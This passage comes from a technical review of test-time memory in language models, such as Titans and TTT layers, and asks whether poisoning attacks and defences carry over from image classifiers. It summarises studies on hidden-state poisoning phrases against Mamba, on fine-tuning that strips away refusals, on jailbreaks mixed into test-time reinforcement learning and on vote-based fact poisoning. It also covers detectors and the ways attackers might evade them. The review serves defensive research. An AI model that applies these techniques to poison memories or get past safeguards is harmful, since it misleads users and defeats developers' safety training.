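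Momentum and forgetting both improve results. Behrouz and colleagues removed one component at a time from a memory used without attention. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual token, so lower is better. Removing forgetting raised perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0 and lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7% to 85.6%. Removing momentum also raised perplexity to 29.0 and lowered accuracy to 87.1%. Their largest model had only 760 million parameters.

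Writing a fact into the memory doesn't guarantee that the model can retrieve it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a small Titans model on sets of 10, 25 and 50 facts. The memory fitted every fact, but the model got only 0% to 40% of them right in free-form answers and 45% to 85% right in multiple-choice tests. The paper proposes a rival method and credits Titans to the wrong authors, so it is hard to know how closely the tested version followed the original design.

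### TTT layers and chunked updates

Titans builds on the TTT layers from *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024). These layers come from the same line of research as the rotation-based TTT that Cong and colleagues attacked, but they minimise the same kind of key–value error as Titans instead of predicting rotations. A TTT layer stores text in the weights $W$ of a linear model or a two-layer network, and it has no momentum or forgetting term. In tests by Behrouz and colleagues, a model with TTT layers found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of text 4.4% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the Titans memory without attention.

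Training such a model involves two loops. In the inner loop, the memory changes as the model processes a text. In the outer loop, developers train the rest of the network to predict the next token, and the gradient flows back through the memory's updates. The outer loop, which TENT lacks, therefore selects keys, values and starting weights that make those updates useful.

Updating after every token is slow, because each gradient depends on the weights that the previous token left behind. Sun and colleagues therefore group tokens into chunks, which they call mini-batches, and compute every gradient in a chunk from the weights at its start:

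$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\ell(W_{t'};\, x_t)$$

where $t'$ is the last token of the previous chunk. The hardware can then compute these gradients in parallel. They also rearranged the calculation into a "dual form" that avoids storing each intermediate set of weights and makes training more than five times as fast. Their chunks hold 16 tokens. Treating all 2,048 tokens of a text as one chunk gave a perplexity of 14.05 in one configuration, and chunks of 16 lowered it to 12.35.

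Within a chunk, one token can't make the next less surprising. Suppose the same key and value appear four times in a row, and each step corrects half the error. Updating one token at a time stores 50%, 75%, 88% and then 94% of the value. If all four are in the same chunk, the model computes each gradient from the same empty memory, and together the four updates store 200%. Developers train the model with chunking, so it can learn smaller steps that limit this overshoot.

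In Sun and colleagues' version, a token can still read what earlier tokens in its chunk have written. Some later designs give up this ability to run faster. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a form in which every token in a chunk reads from the weights left by the previous chunk, so the memory can't supply anything from earlier in the same chunk.

A chunk contains consecutive tokens from one text, while a classifier's batch may contain images from many users.

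### Later designs and their status

Several successors change what the memory learns from. *ATLAS* (2025) fits it to a window of recent tokens instead of only the current one. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes the target the model's internal representation at the next position, so surprise is closer to its everyday meaning. The Google post also introduces YAAD, which uses the Huber loss. This loss behaves like squared error for small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, so beyond some point a larger error no longer increases the gradient.

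Other designs change where the memory sits. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) has all layers write to one shared memory. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that earlier TTT designs usually replaced attention with new layers, and instead updates part of the network's existing feed-forward layers. *Titan-Llama* (2026) attaches external memory modules to already trained models. The Hope architecture from *Nested Learning* (2025) combines a self-modifying version of Titans with memories that update at different frequencies.

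Most of this is still research. *Titans* appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 and promised code. *Titans Revisited* (2025) tried to reproduce the model but found no accompanying code and several design choices that *Titans* hadn't fully specified. Google's December 2025 post doesn't mention any product that uses Titans.

In 2025, Alibaba and Moonshot AI released downloadable weights for models that use the simpler matrix memories. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses Kimi Delta Attention. Behrouz and colleagues show that Titans with a matrix memory and no momentum follows essentially the same update rule as Gated DeltaNet. One small difference is that Gated DeltaNet measures the error after forgetting, while Titans measures it before.

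### Updating a language model's ordinary weights

Other methods have no dedicated memory and fine-tune the language model itself on test inputs. *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) retrieves texts similar to the input (50, for example) and trains on them. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2025) temporarily update the model's parameters to improve reasoning on unfamiliar tasks.

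*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2025) describes TLM, the method closest to an adapting classifier. TLM has no correct answer to compute a loss on, so it lowers the perplexity of the user's input $x$ instead. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains low-rank adaptation (LoRA) matrices, a small set of weights added to the model.

TLM does favour high-perplexity inputs. With $P(x)$ as the perplexity of an input, it minimises $s(x)\,P(x)$, where

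$$s(x) = \lambda\,\frac{P(x)}{P_0} \;\text{ if } P(x) > P_0, \qquad s(x) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $P_0 = e^3$, or about 20. An input with a perplexity of 10 has no effect, one with 40 gets a weight of 0.2, and one with 400 gets 2.0. The effect on the gradient is stronger than these weights suggest. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the gradient of the weighted loss is

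$$s(x)\,\nabla P(x) = \frac{\lambda}{P_0}\,P(x)^2\,\nabla \log P(x)$$

when $s(x)$ counts as a constant. For the same $\nabla \log P$, ten times the perplexity gives a hundred times the gradient. Hu and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates according to recent gradients, so the difference in the actual weight changes would be smaller. The preference is still the opposite of EATA's entropy filter.

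This selection contributes little to the reported improvement. On geography questions, TLM raised Llama3-8B's score for overlap with the reference answers from 0.245 to 0.321 with selection and to 0.319 without it. Entropy minimisation usually made performance worse. TENT lowered the geography score to 0.078, and EATA cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76.1% to 2.5%.

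The online version of TLM updates the model once every 100 test samples and scored 0.279 on geography. The published algorithm creates the LoRA matrices once and never resets them between batches, so what the model learns from one input affects its answers to later ones.

The boundary between memories and ordinary weights isn't always clear. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces its method with a toy model that updates its feed-forward weights on the next-token loss as it processes a text. For comparison with a classifier, how long such changes last and whose inputs they affect matter more than whether the weights count as memory.

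### Who shares the memory, and for how long

Sun and colleagues explain that in TTT layers, every text begins with the same learned weights, which then change separately for each text. A server may process many users' texts in parallel, but the pseudocode in *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025) gives the fast weights (the ones that change during use) a batch dimension, so each text has its own copy. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) likewise defines test-time memory as specific to one sequence, while the pretrained weights stay fixed. *Universal Test-Time Training* shares memory between layers, but the writes are still made separately within each sequence.

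The Titans paper doesn't say when the memory resets or whether users could share it. The Google post doesn't say whether the memory survives the end of a text. It calls the storage "permanent", but the word can't be literal because the post also describes a forgetting term that discards old information.

| Design | Training signal | Normalisation | What changes | Who shares the state | When it resets |
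|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with TENT | Entropy of its predictions | Across the batch (BN) | BN scales and shifts | Everyone using the same adapting model | Never, except in the episodic variant |
| Titans | Error in the value returned for a key | Per token (queries and keys) | Weights of the memory network, plus momentum | Not stated | Not stated |
| TTT layers | Error in the value returned for a key | Per token (layer normalisation) | Weights of a linear model or small network | Tokens of one sequence | At the start of each sequence |
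| Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention | Error in the value returned for a key | Per token (keys) | A matrix | Not fixed by the update rule | Not fixed by the update rule |
| TLM | Perplexity of the input | Per token, as in the underlying model | LoRA matrices | All inputs in the test stream; users not discussed | No reset in the published algorithm |

Per-token normalisation uses only the numbers in one token's vector. Titans divides each query and key by its own length, and the layer normalisation in a TTT layer takes its mean and variance over the features of a single token. Neither averages over other users' inputs, whereas BN does when it recomputes its statistics.

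The update rules don't determine how long a memory lasts. An operator could save the weights at the end of a conversation and load them when the same user returns, or use one memory for all users and let it keep changing. In the second case, one user's text would affect other users' answers, as can happen with images when an adapting classifier keeps its updated weights. None of the memory designs in the table includes such a service.

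## Which attack and defence results carry over to language-model memories

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a poisoning test of Titans' memory, TTT layers or Gated DeltaNet. The closest experiments are attacks on models that store text by a different rule or update their ordinary weights during use. We have to use the update rules to infer how poisoning would affect memories written by gradient steps.

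### Erasing text that Mamba has stored

Mamba is a language model that replaces attention with a hidden state of fixed size. For each token $x_t$, it updates that state $h$ as follows:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t$$

Mamba uses each token to compute $\bar A_t$, which sets how much of the old state it keeps, and $\bar B_t$, which sets how strongly it writes that token. The forgetting term in Titans works much like $\bar A_t$. But Titans writes a prediction error, while Mamba writes the token whether or not its state already contains it.

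Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, argue that a short phrase can erase most of what the model's hidden state holds from earlier text. If each token in the phrase keeps at most 40% of the old state, six tokens leave at most about 0.4%.

To test this, researchers gave models the abstract of a research paper, a phrase meant to erase it from memory, six unrelated abstracts, and then true-or-false questions about the first abstract. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers. With no added instructions, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 0.24 without a phrase and averaged 0.09 across seven phrases. The researchers describe this as a 62% drop, but accuracy fell only from about 62% to 55%, because the model could barely do the task to begin with. Five of the seven phrases had a statistically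 significant effect.

Some of the information may have survived. When a reminder to focus on the first abstract came before the questions, Mamba's average score under attack rose to 0.17. This later reminder couldn't have helped if the state no longer held anything about that abstract.

SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, scored at least 0.98 with every phrase. But SmolLM3 had been trained to follow instructions and Mamba hadn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba layers with attention, also withstood all seven phrases.

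Le Mercier and colleagues found stronger effects on Jamba when they added similar text before a malicious instruction. The instruction's success score rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on Jamba but fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama transformer. They take this as evidence of a weakness specific to state space models, the family that includes Mamba. But one component of the added text, used alone, multiplied the score by about 1.46 in both models, so the difference between the models may come from how they respond to particular instructions.

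These experiments are still the best evidence that text from one source can damage a model's recall of text from another in the same input. Titans could have the same weakness if an attacker can find ordinary tokens that produce a high forgetting rate. Gated DeltaNet shrinks its whole matrix by one factor per token, which makes it more like Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba. The seven phrases had mixed effects on Mamba-2, but a targeted search found others that reduced it to guessing.

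### Fine-tuning on one user's request

Some services might fine-tune a model on examples a user submits, answer the user's request and then restore the original weights. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested whether this weakens a model's refusals. They generated ten answers to each of 50 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if at least one answer was both harmful and coherent.

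When the attacker supplied the training examples, the average success rate across models reached 95% with low-rank updates. When the model trained only on the harmful request itself, the average rose from 4% to 17%. The second result is less certain, because the averages appear to be taken at whichever number of training steps worked best for each model, and two of the smaller models became more compliant after one step but less compliant than the original after ten. Training on the request had little effect on the two largest models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, and no effect through a commercial fine-tuning service.

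In these attacks, the user who submits the harmful text also receives the harmful answer. The weights then return to their original values, so the experiments don't show a lasting effect or harm to anyone else. They do show that a few gradient steps can undo behaviour that developers trained into a model's ordinary weights. Updating a Titans memory leaves those weights unchanged, so the success rates may not carry over. The memory's outputs could still affect whether the model refuses, but this needs separate testing.

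### Reinforcing the majority answer

Self-training has a closer counterpart in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The model answers an unlabelled question many times, takes the most common answer as correct, and adjusts its weights to make that answer more likely. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on competition mathematics with five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They then mixed in jailbreak prompts (prompts that try to get a model to comply with harmful requests), which made up 37.5% of the mixed data.

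Surprisingly, the models usually refused more often after training on data that included jailbreaks. The share of harmful answers fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and jailbreak collection, stayed the same in one, and rose in one, from 82% to 94% for Qwen-1.5B. Some of the decreases may have nothing to do with the jailbreaks. For example, Llama-3B's share of harmful answers on one collection fell from 35% to 16% with jailbreaks in the data, but to 5% when it trained on mathematics alone.

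Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whatever behaviour dominates at the start, but their results fit this poorly. In the three cases where most answers were harmful to begin with, the rate of harmful answers rose in one, fell slightly in another, and fell from 74% to 0% in the third. A better explanation is that TTRL extracted its labels from the last token of each answer. Refusals tend to end alike, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 17 of 64 answers are refusals with the same ending and the other 47 all end differently from one another, the refusals' ending is the most common and becomes the label.

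The poisoning consistently reduced accuracy on the mathematics questions. Compared with TTRL on mathematics alone, the models lost between 1.5 and 14 percentage points, even though the researchers trained longer to compensate for the extra prompts. The largest loss, for Llama-8B, depends on a baseline that the paper gives as 14% in one place and 11% in another. Llama-1B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 10.8% with mathematics alone, but fell to 1.2% with two of the jailbreak collections. This is direct evidence that harmful inputs can damage a language model's answers to unrelated questions by changing its stored weights.

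But much of the damage doesn't require an attacker. Mixing in 50 ordinary instructions also reduced accuracy for all five models. Llama-3B lost 14.6 points, more than with any jailbreak collection. The instructions also increased the share of harmful answers in every model, by 2 to 16 points.

A deliberate attack increased harmful answers more. When every prompt combined a jailbreak with a mathematics question, Llama-8B's rate of harmful answers on a separate jailbreak collection rose from about 1% to 45%, and its mathematics accuracy fell to 3.3%. When the jailbreaks in the prompts came from a different source, the rate rose for the first 100 steps and then returned to its starting level.

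### One user's documents or everybody's memory

Memory poisoning could affect two kinds of service. In the first, an assistant reads a user's own notes together with web pages or emails from strangers. If all of this text feeds one memory, a stranger's page can affect what the assistant recalls from the notes. This requires no unusual design, because the memory in a TTT layer lasts for the whole sequence. In the second, many users write to one shared memory, though such a service is so far only hypothetical for these memories.

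Evidence from a different training process suggests that one user can change a language model for everyone. Some companies periodically retrain their models on users' votes for good and bad answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that a user who can only write prompts and vote can teach a model false facts this way. As an upper limit, the paper also tests an attacker who can insert training examples directly. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so monitoring overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed the attack.

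TLM, the method that Hu and colleagues use to adapt a model to unlabelled text, is closer to shared test-time learning. They explain why training on a question may improve the answer to it, and the same calculation applies when the text comes from someone else. If the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ to make a text $u$ more likely, the log-probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ changes by approximately

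$$\eta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(u)\big]^\top \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

When $u$ is the question itself, the product is usually positive. Hu and colleagues found it non-negative in 98.75% of the cases they measured on question-and-answer pairs. They didn't measure it for an attacker's $u$ and another user's question, where it could be negative, which would make the correct answer less likely. TLM would be a good method for testing this case because it never resets its learned weights between inputs.

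Many AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) keep their memories as stored items that they can look up later. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that poisoning affected every such system it tested, though to very different degrees, depending in large part on how the system processed information between storing and retrieving it. When the items are text, an operator can at least search for a bad one and delete it. A memory held in weights stores many associations in the same numbers, so it is harder to inspect, and one source's contribution is harder to remove.

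### The conditions each attack needs

The Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) and the sample-wise trigger attack both change the mean and variance used to normalise another person's image. Titans and TTT layers normalise each token separately, so these attacks don't carry over. The Feature Collapse Attack doesn't carry over either, because it did as much harm when only the batch statistics changed.

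Cong and colleagues' attack on rotation-based test-time training (TTT) needs only weight updates that carry over to later inputs. A language-model memory that receives both trusted and untrusted text meets the same basic condition. We can't estimate the size of the effect on such a memory from the 37-point loss of accuracy on blurred images, because the task and the update rule are different.

We also have to separate the harm caused by false text from the harm added by the memory. If a web page gives the wrong city for a conference and the memory stores it, the memory is working correctly, and an ordinary transformer with that page in its input could repeat the error. The memory adds harm if the false statement lasts longer than it would without the memory, or if storing it damages the recall of other text.

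Titans combines its memory with attention, so a poisoned page that attention can still reach may change the answer even if the memory plays no part. To isolate the memory's effect, researchers could run the same text twice, blocking memory updates from the poisoned page in one run, and ask the question after the page has left the attention window. Similarly, DIA's success against TENT in image classifiers didn't show that the stored weights were harmful.

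### Entropy and surprise give different signals

TENT's entropy gradient falls to zero when a prediction is completely uncertain, but the gradient of a linear memory's squared-error loss grows in proportion to the error.

| Property | Entropy minimisation | Hard pseudo-labels | Linear associative memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely uncertain or badly predicted input | No update | Strong update | Strong update |
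| Confident or well-predicted input | Weak update | Weak update | Weak update |
| What the update strengthens | Classes already ahead | The model's own label | A value computed from the input |
| Same input repeated | Keeps increasing confidence | Keeps increasing confidence | Stops changing the memory once it is stored |

Poison designed to exploit a classifier's entropy may be useless against a memory that learns from its own error. The Notch High Entropy attack works on TENT by making the classifier uncertain among the wrong labels. An associative memory has no such list of labels, and uncertainty about the next word doesn't determine how large the memory's error is.

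In a linear memory, we can calculate how much one stored item interferes with another. Suppose the memory $M$ writes value $v$ for key $k$, using the delta rule with step size $\beta$. Its answer to an unrelated query $q$ then changes by

$$\beta\,(v-Mk)\,(k^\top q)$$

If $k$ and $q$ are at right angles, a write to $k$ doesn't change the answer to $q$. If their cosine similarity is 0.1, a complete write changes the answer to $q$ by only a tenth of the original error at $k$. Writing the same pair again changes nothing, because the error is now zero. This limits what an attacker can achieve by repetition, at least when the memory has no momentum and updates once per token. Different keys can still interfere in different ways, and a deep memory network has no equally simple limit because all its associations share weights.

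The memory's target comes from the input, so it avoids the direct feedback that makes self-training dangerous, but indirect feedback is still possible. If a model gives a wrong answer and then stores it as part of the conversation, it may strengthen the mistake. In a network with several memory layers, an error in an early layer also changes the keys and values that later layers store.

### Obstacles for an attacker

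An image attacker can follow a gradient to change thousands of pixel values slightly. Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change it in such small steps. But the Mamba experiments suggest that this obstacle is fairly weak. An automated search that tried 1,000 random tokens at each of six positions found phrases that almost completely overwrote the state in the first layer. Most of the phrases found by optimising for that layer did less damage to recall than phrases written in plain language, so an attacker also has to find the right objective.

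The learned keys and values may be a bigger obstacle for attackers. In the main version of Titans, attention mixes information between tokens before the memory computes a key, so the same word can have different keys in different documents. An attacker who can't see the user's notes doesn't know exactly which keys to imitate. They could still guess likely subjects, and public model weights would let them test attacks on their own computer. The model also computes its step sizes and forgetting rates from the text. These learned settings might suppress malicious text, but training on ordinary documents doesn't specifically optimise them for that.

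Later text overwrites poison as well as useful information, so a false statement fades unless something repeats it. Short-lived poison can still matter if the user asks the relevant question soon afterwards.

The recovery that Cong and colleagues observed doesn't carry over so easily to language-model memories. New images taught their TTT model the same general features that the poison had damaged, and its accuracy returned. But a language model's memory may hold a specific fact, such as a meeting place, that a document mentions only once. If poison erases that fact, reading more documents won't restore it unless one of them repeats it. False information would fade along with any remaining trace of the information it replaced.

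### Filters that work on text

An entropy filter protects TENT from some poison by skipping images the classifier is uncertain about. A surprise-driven memory, however, should usually write unexpected information more strongly, because it doesn't yet contain that information. A filter that rejected every large error would therefore block new facts along with attacks. Limiting the size of the gradient, as the Huber loss in YAAD does, is less drastic. It would weaken an attack that relied on a few extreme tokens, but not one that spread its effect over many ordinary ones.

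TLM might still work well with a stricter filter, since its preference for high-perplexity inputs contributed little to its results. An operator could test whether ignoring the most extreme inputs improves security without losing much of the benefit.

Khattar and colleagues tried a simple filter for TTRL that gave a reward only if the majority answer was a number. It worked for one model when the jailbreaks were separate from the mathematics questions. It failed when each prompt contained both a jailbreak and a mathematics question, because the model still produced a number.

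Checking a model's internal activations may work better than checking one property of its answers. Le Mercier and colleagues' *CLASP* (2026) describes a detector that looks for unusual activations inside Mamba. It reports a document-level F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 99.3%. The score fell to an average of 91.6% on phrases structured differently from those in the training data. The tests used job applicants' CVs, and the detector would need retraining for a Titans memory because it was trained on Mamba's activations.

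Antonelli and colleagues instead check what the update did. Their detector measures whether fine-tuning has made the model more likely to produce a private set of harmful answers. On four models, it caught every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless requests. They set the detector's threshold using half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, so the test attacks closely resembled those used to set the threshold. They expect that an attacker who learned or guessed the private set could probably evade the detector.

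An operator could apply the same idea to a memory by asking the model a fixed set of questions before and after an update. This would help find broad damage, such as weaker refusals, but would probably miss a single changed fact in one user's notes, because the fixed questions wouldn't cover it.

Unlike many image classifiers, a language-model service can usually tell a user's own notes from a retrieved web page. It could therefore let the model attend to the page without letting the page update the memory. The model would then be worse at recalling useful information from that page much later. A separate memory for each source would preserve more information, but it would need more storage and a way to decide which memory to use.

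### Slowing or undoing memory updates

Weight averaging would protect the memory from a brief attack by slowing all learning, which makes it a poor fit for facts mentioned once. Averaging makes more sense for weights that adapt slowly to a subject or writing style over many inputs.

CoTTA's resistance probably came more from its use of altered copies of each image. For text, the service could paraphrase a passage several times and store only the content that all the versions share. That might remove an effect that depends on exact wording, but a clearly written false statement would survive, and every paraphrase would add computing time.

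The forgetting term in Titans closely resembles the defence of randomly returning a few weights to their original values. Both limit how long poison can last, but they remove useful information at the same rate as the poison. The Mamba experiments show that an attack on a recurrent memory can also work by making it forget. Resetting all the memory weights at the start of each user's conversation is more dependable, because it prevents one user's poison from reaching another through that memory. It does not protect a user whose conversation contains both trusted notes and a malicious page, unless the service also resets the memory between the two.

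Median batch normalisation doesn't help a model that normalises each token separately, because there are no batch statistics to corrupt. Taking the median of the updates within one chunk of text would be a different defence, and it would probably do harm. If one token in 16 contains a new fact, the median may discard the update that would store it. A median over updates from many users seems more promising for shared weights, since it could limit the influence of a small group of attackers, but it would also suppress useful information that only a few users supplied.

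### Results that carry over

The table gives a verdict on whether each result carries over to language-model memories, and a separate verdict for other language models that learn during use where the two differ. Each verdict is an inference unless the table cites a direct test.

| Result from image classifiers | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| DIA changes other predictions through shared batch statistics | Does not carry over | The memory designs discussed here normalise each token separately |
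| The sample-wise attack redirects images with a trigger | Does not carry over | It also depends on shared batch statistics |
| Poison harms later inputs through stored updates, as in the attack on TTT | Carries over under conditions | Trusted and untrusted text must write to the same memory without a reset in between; Mamba provides related direct evidence |
| Shared weights spread harm between users | Carries over under conditions | Users must share a memory or other weights that keep changing |
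| Self-training can damage answers to unrelated inputs | Carries over under conditions | Directly shown for TTRL; a memory would have to store text influenced by its own errors |
| High-entropy poison exploits TENT's loss | Does not carry over | An associative memory learns from its error in returning a value |
| Later benign inputs repair the model | Carries over under conditions | Later text must repeat the information that was lost |
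| An entropy filter blocks uncertain poison | Does not carry over | A memory needs to store unexpected information |
| Weight averaging limits short attacks | Carries over under conditions | It suits slow adaptation, not facts mentioned once |
| Gradual restoration limits lasting harm | Carries over under conditions | The service must be able to tolerate losing useful information as well |
| A full reset removes stored poison | Carries over | It must restore all the memory's stored state, including momentum |
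| Median batch normalisation protects other inputs | Does not carry over | There is no shared batch mean to protect |
| Success while the poison is still present does not prove a lasting effect | Carries over | Tests must separate the memory from text that attention can still read |
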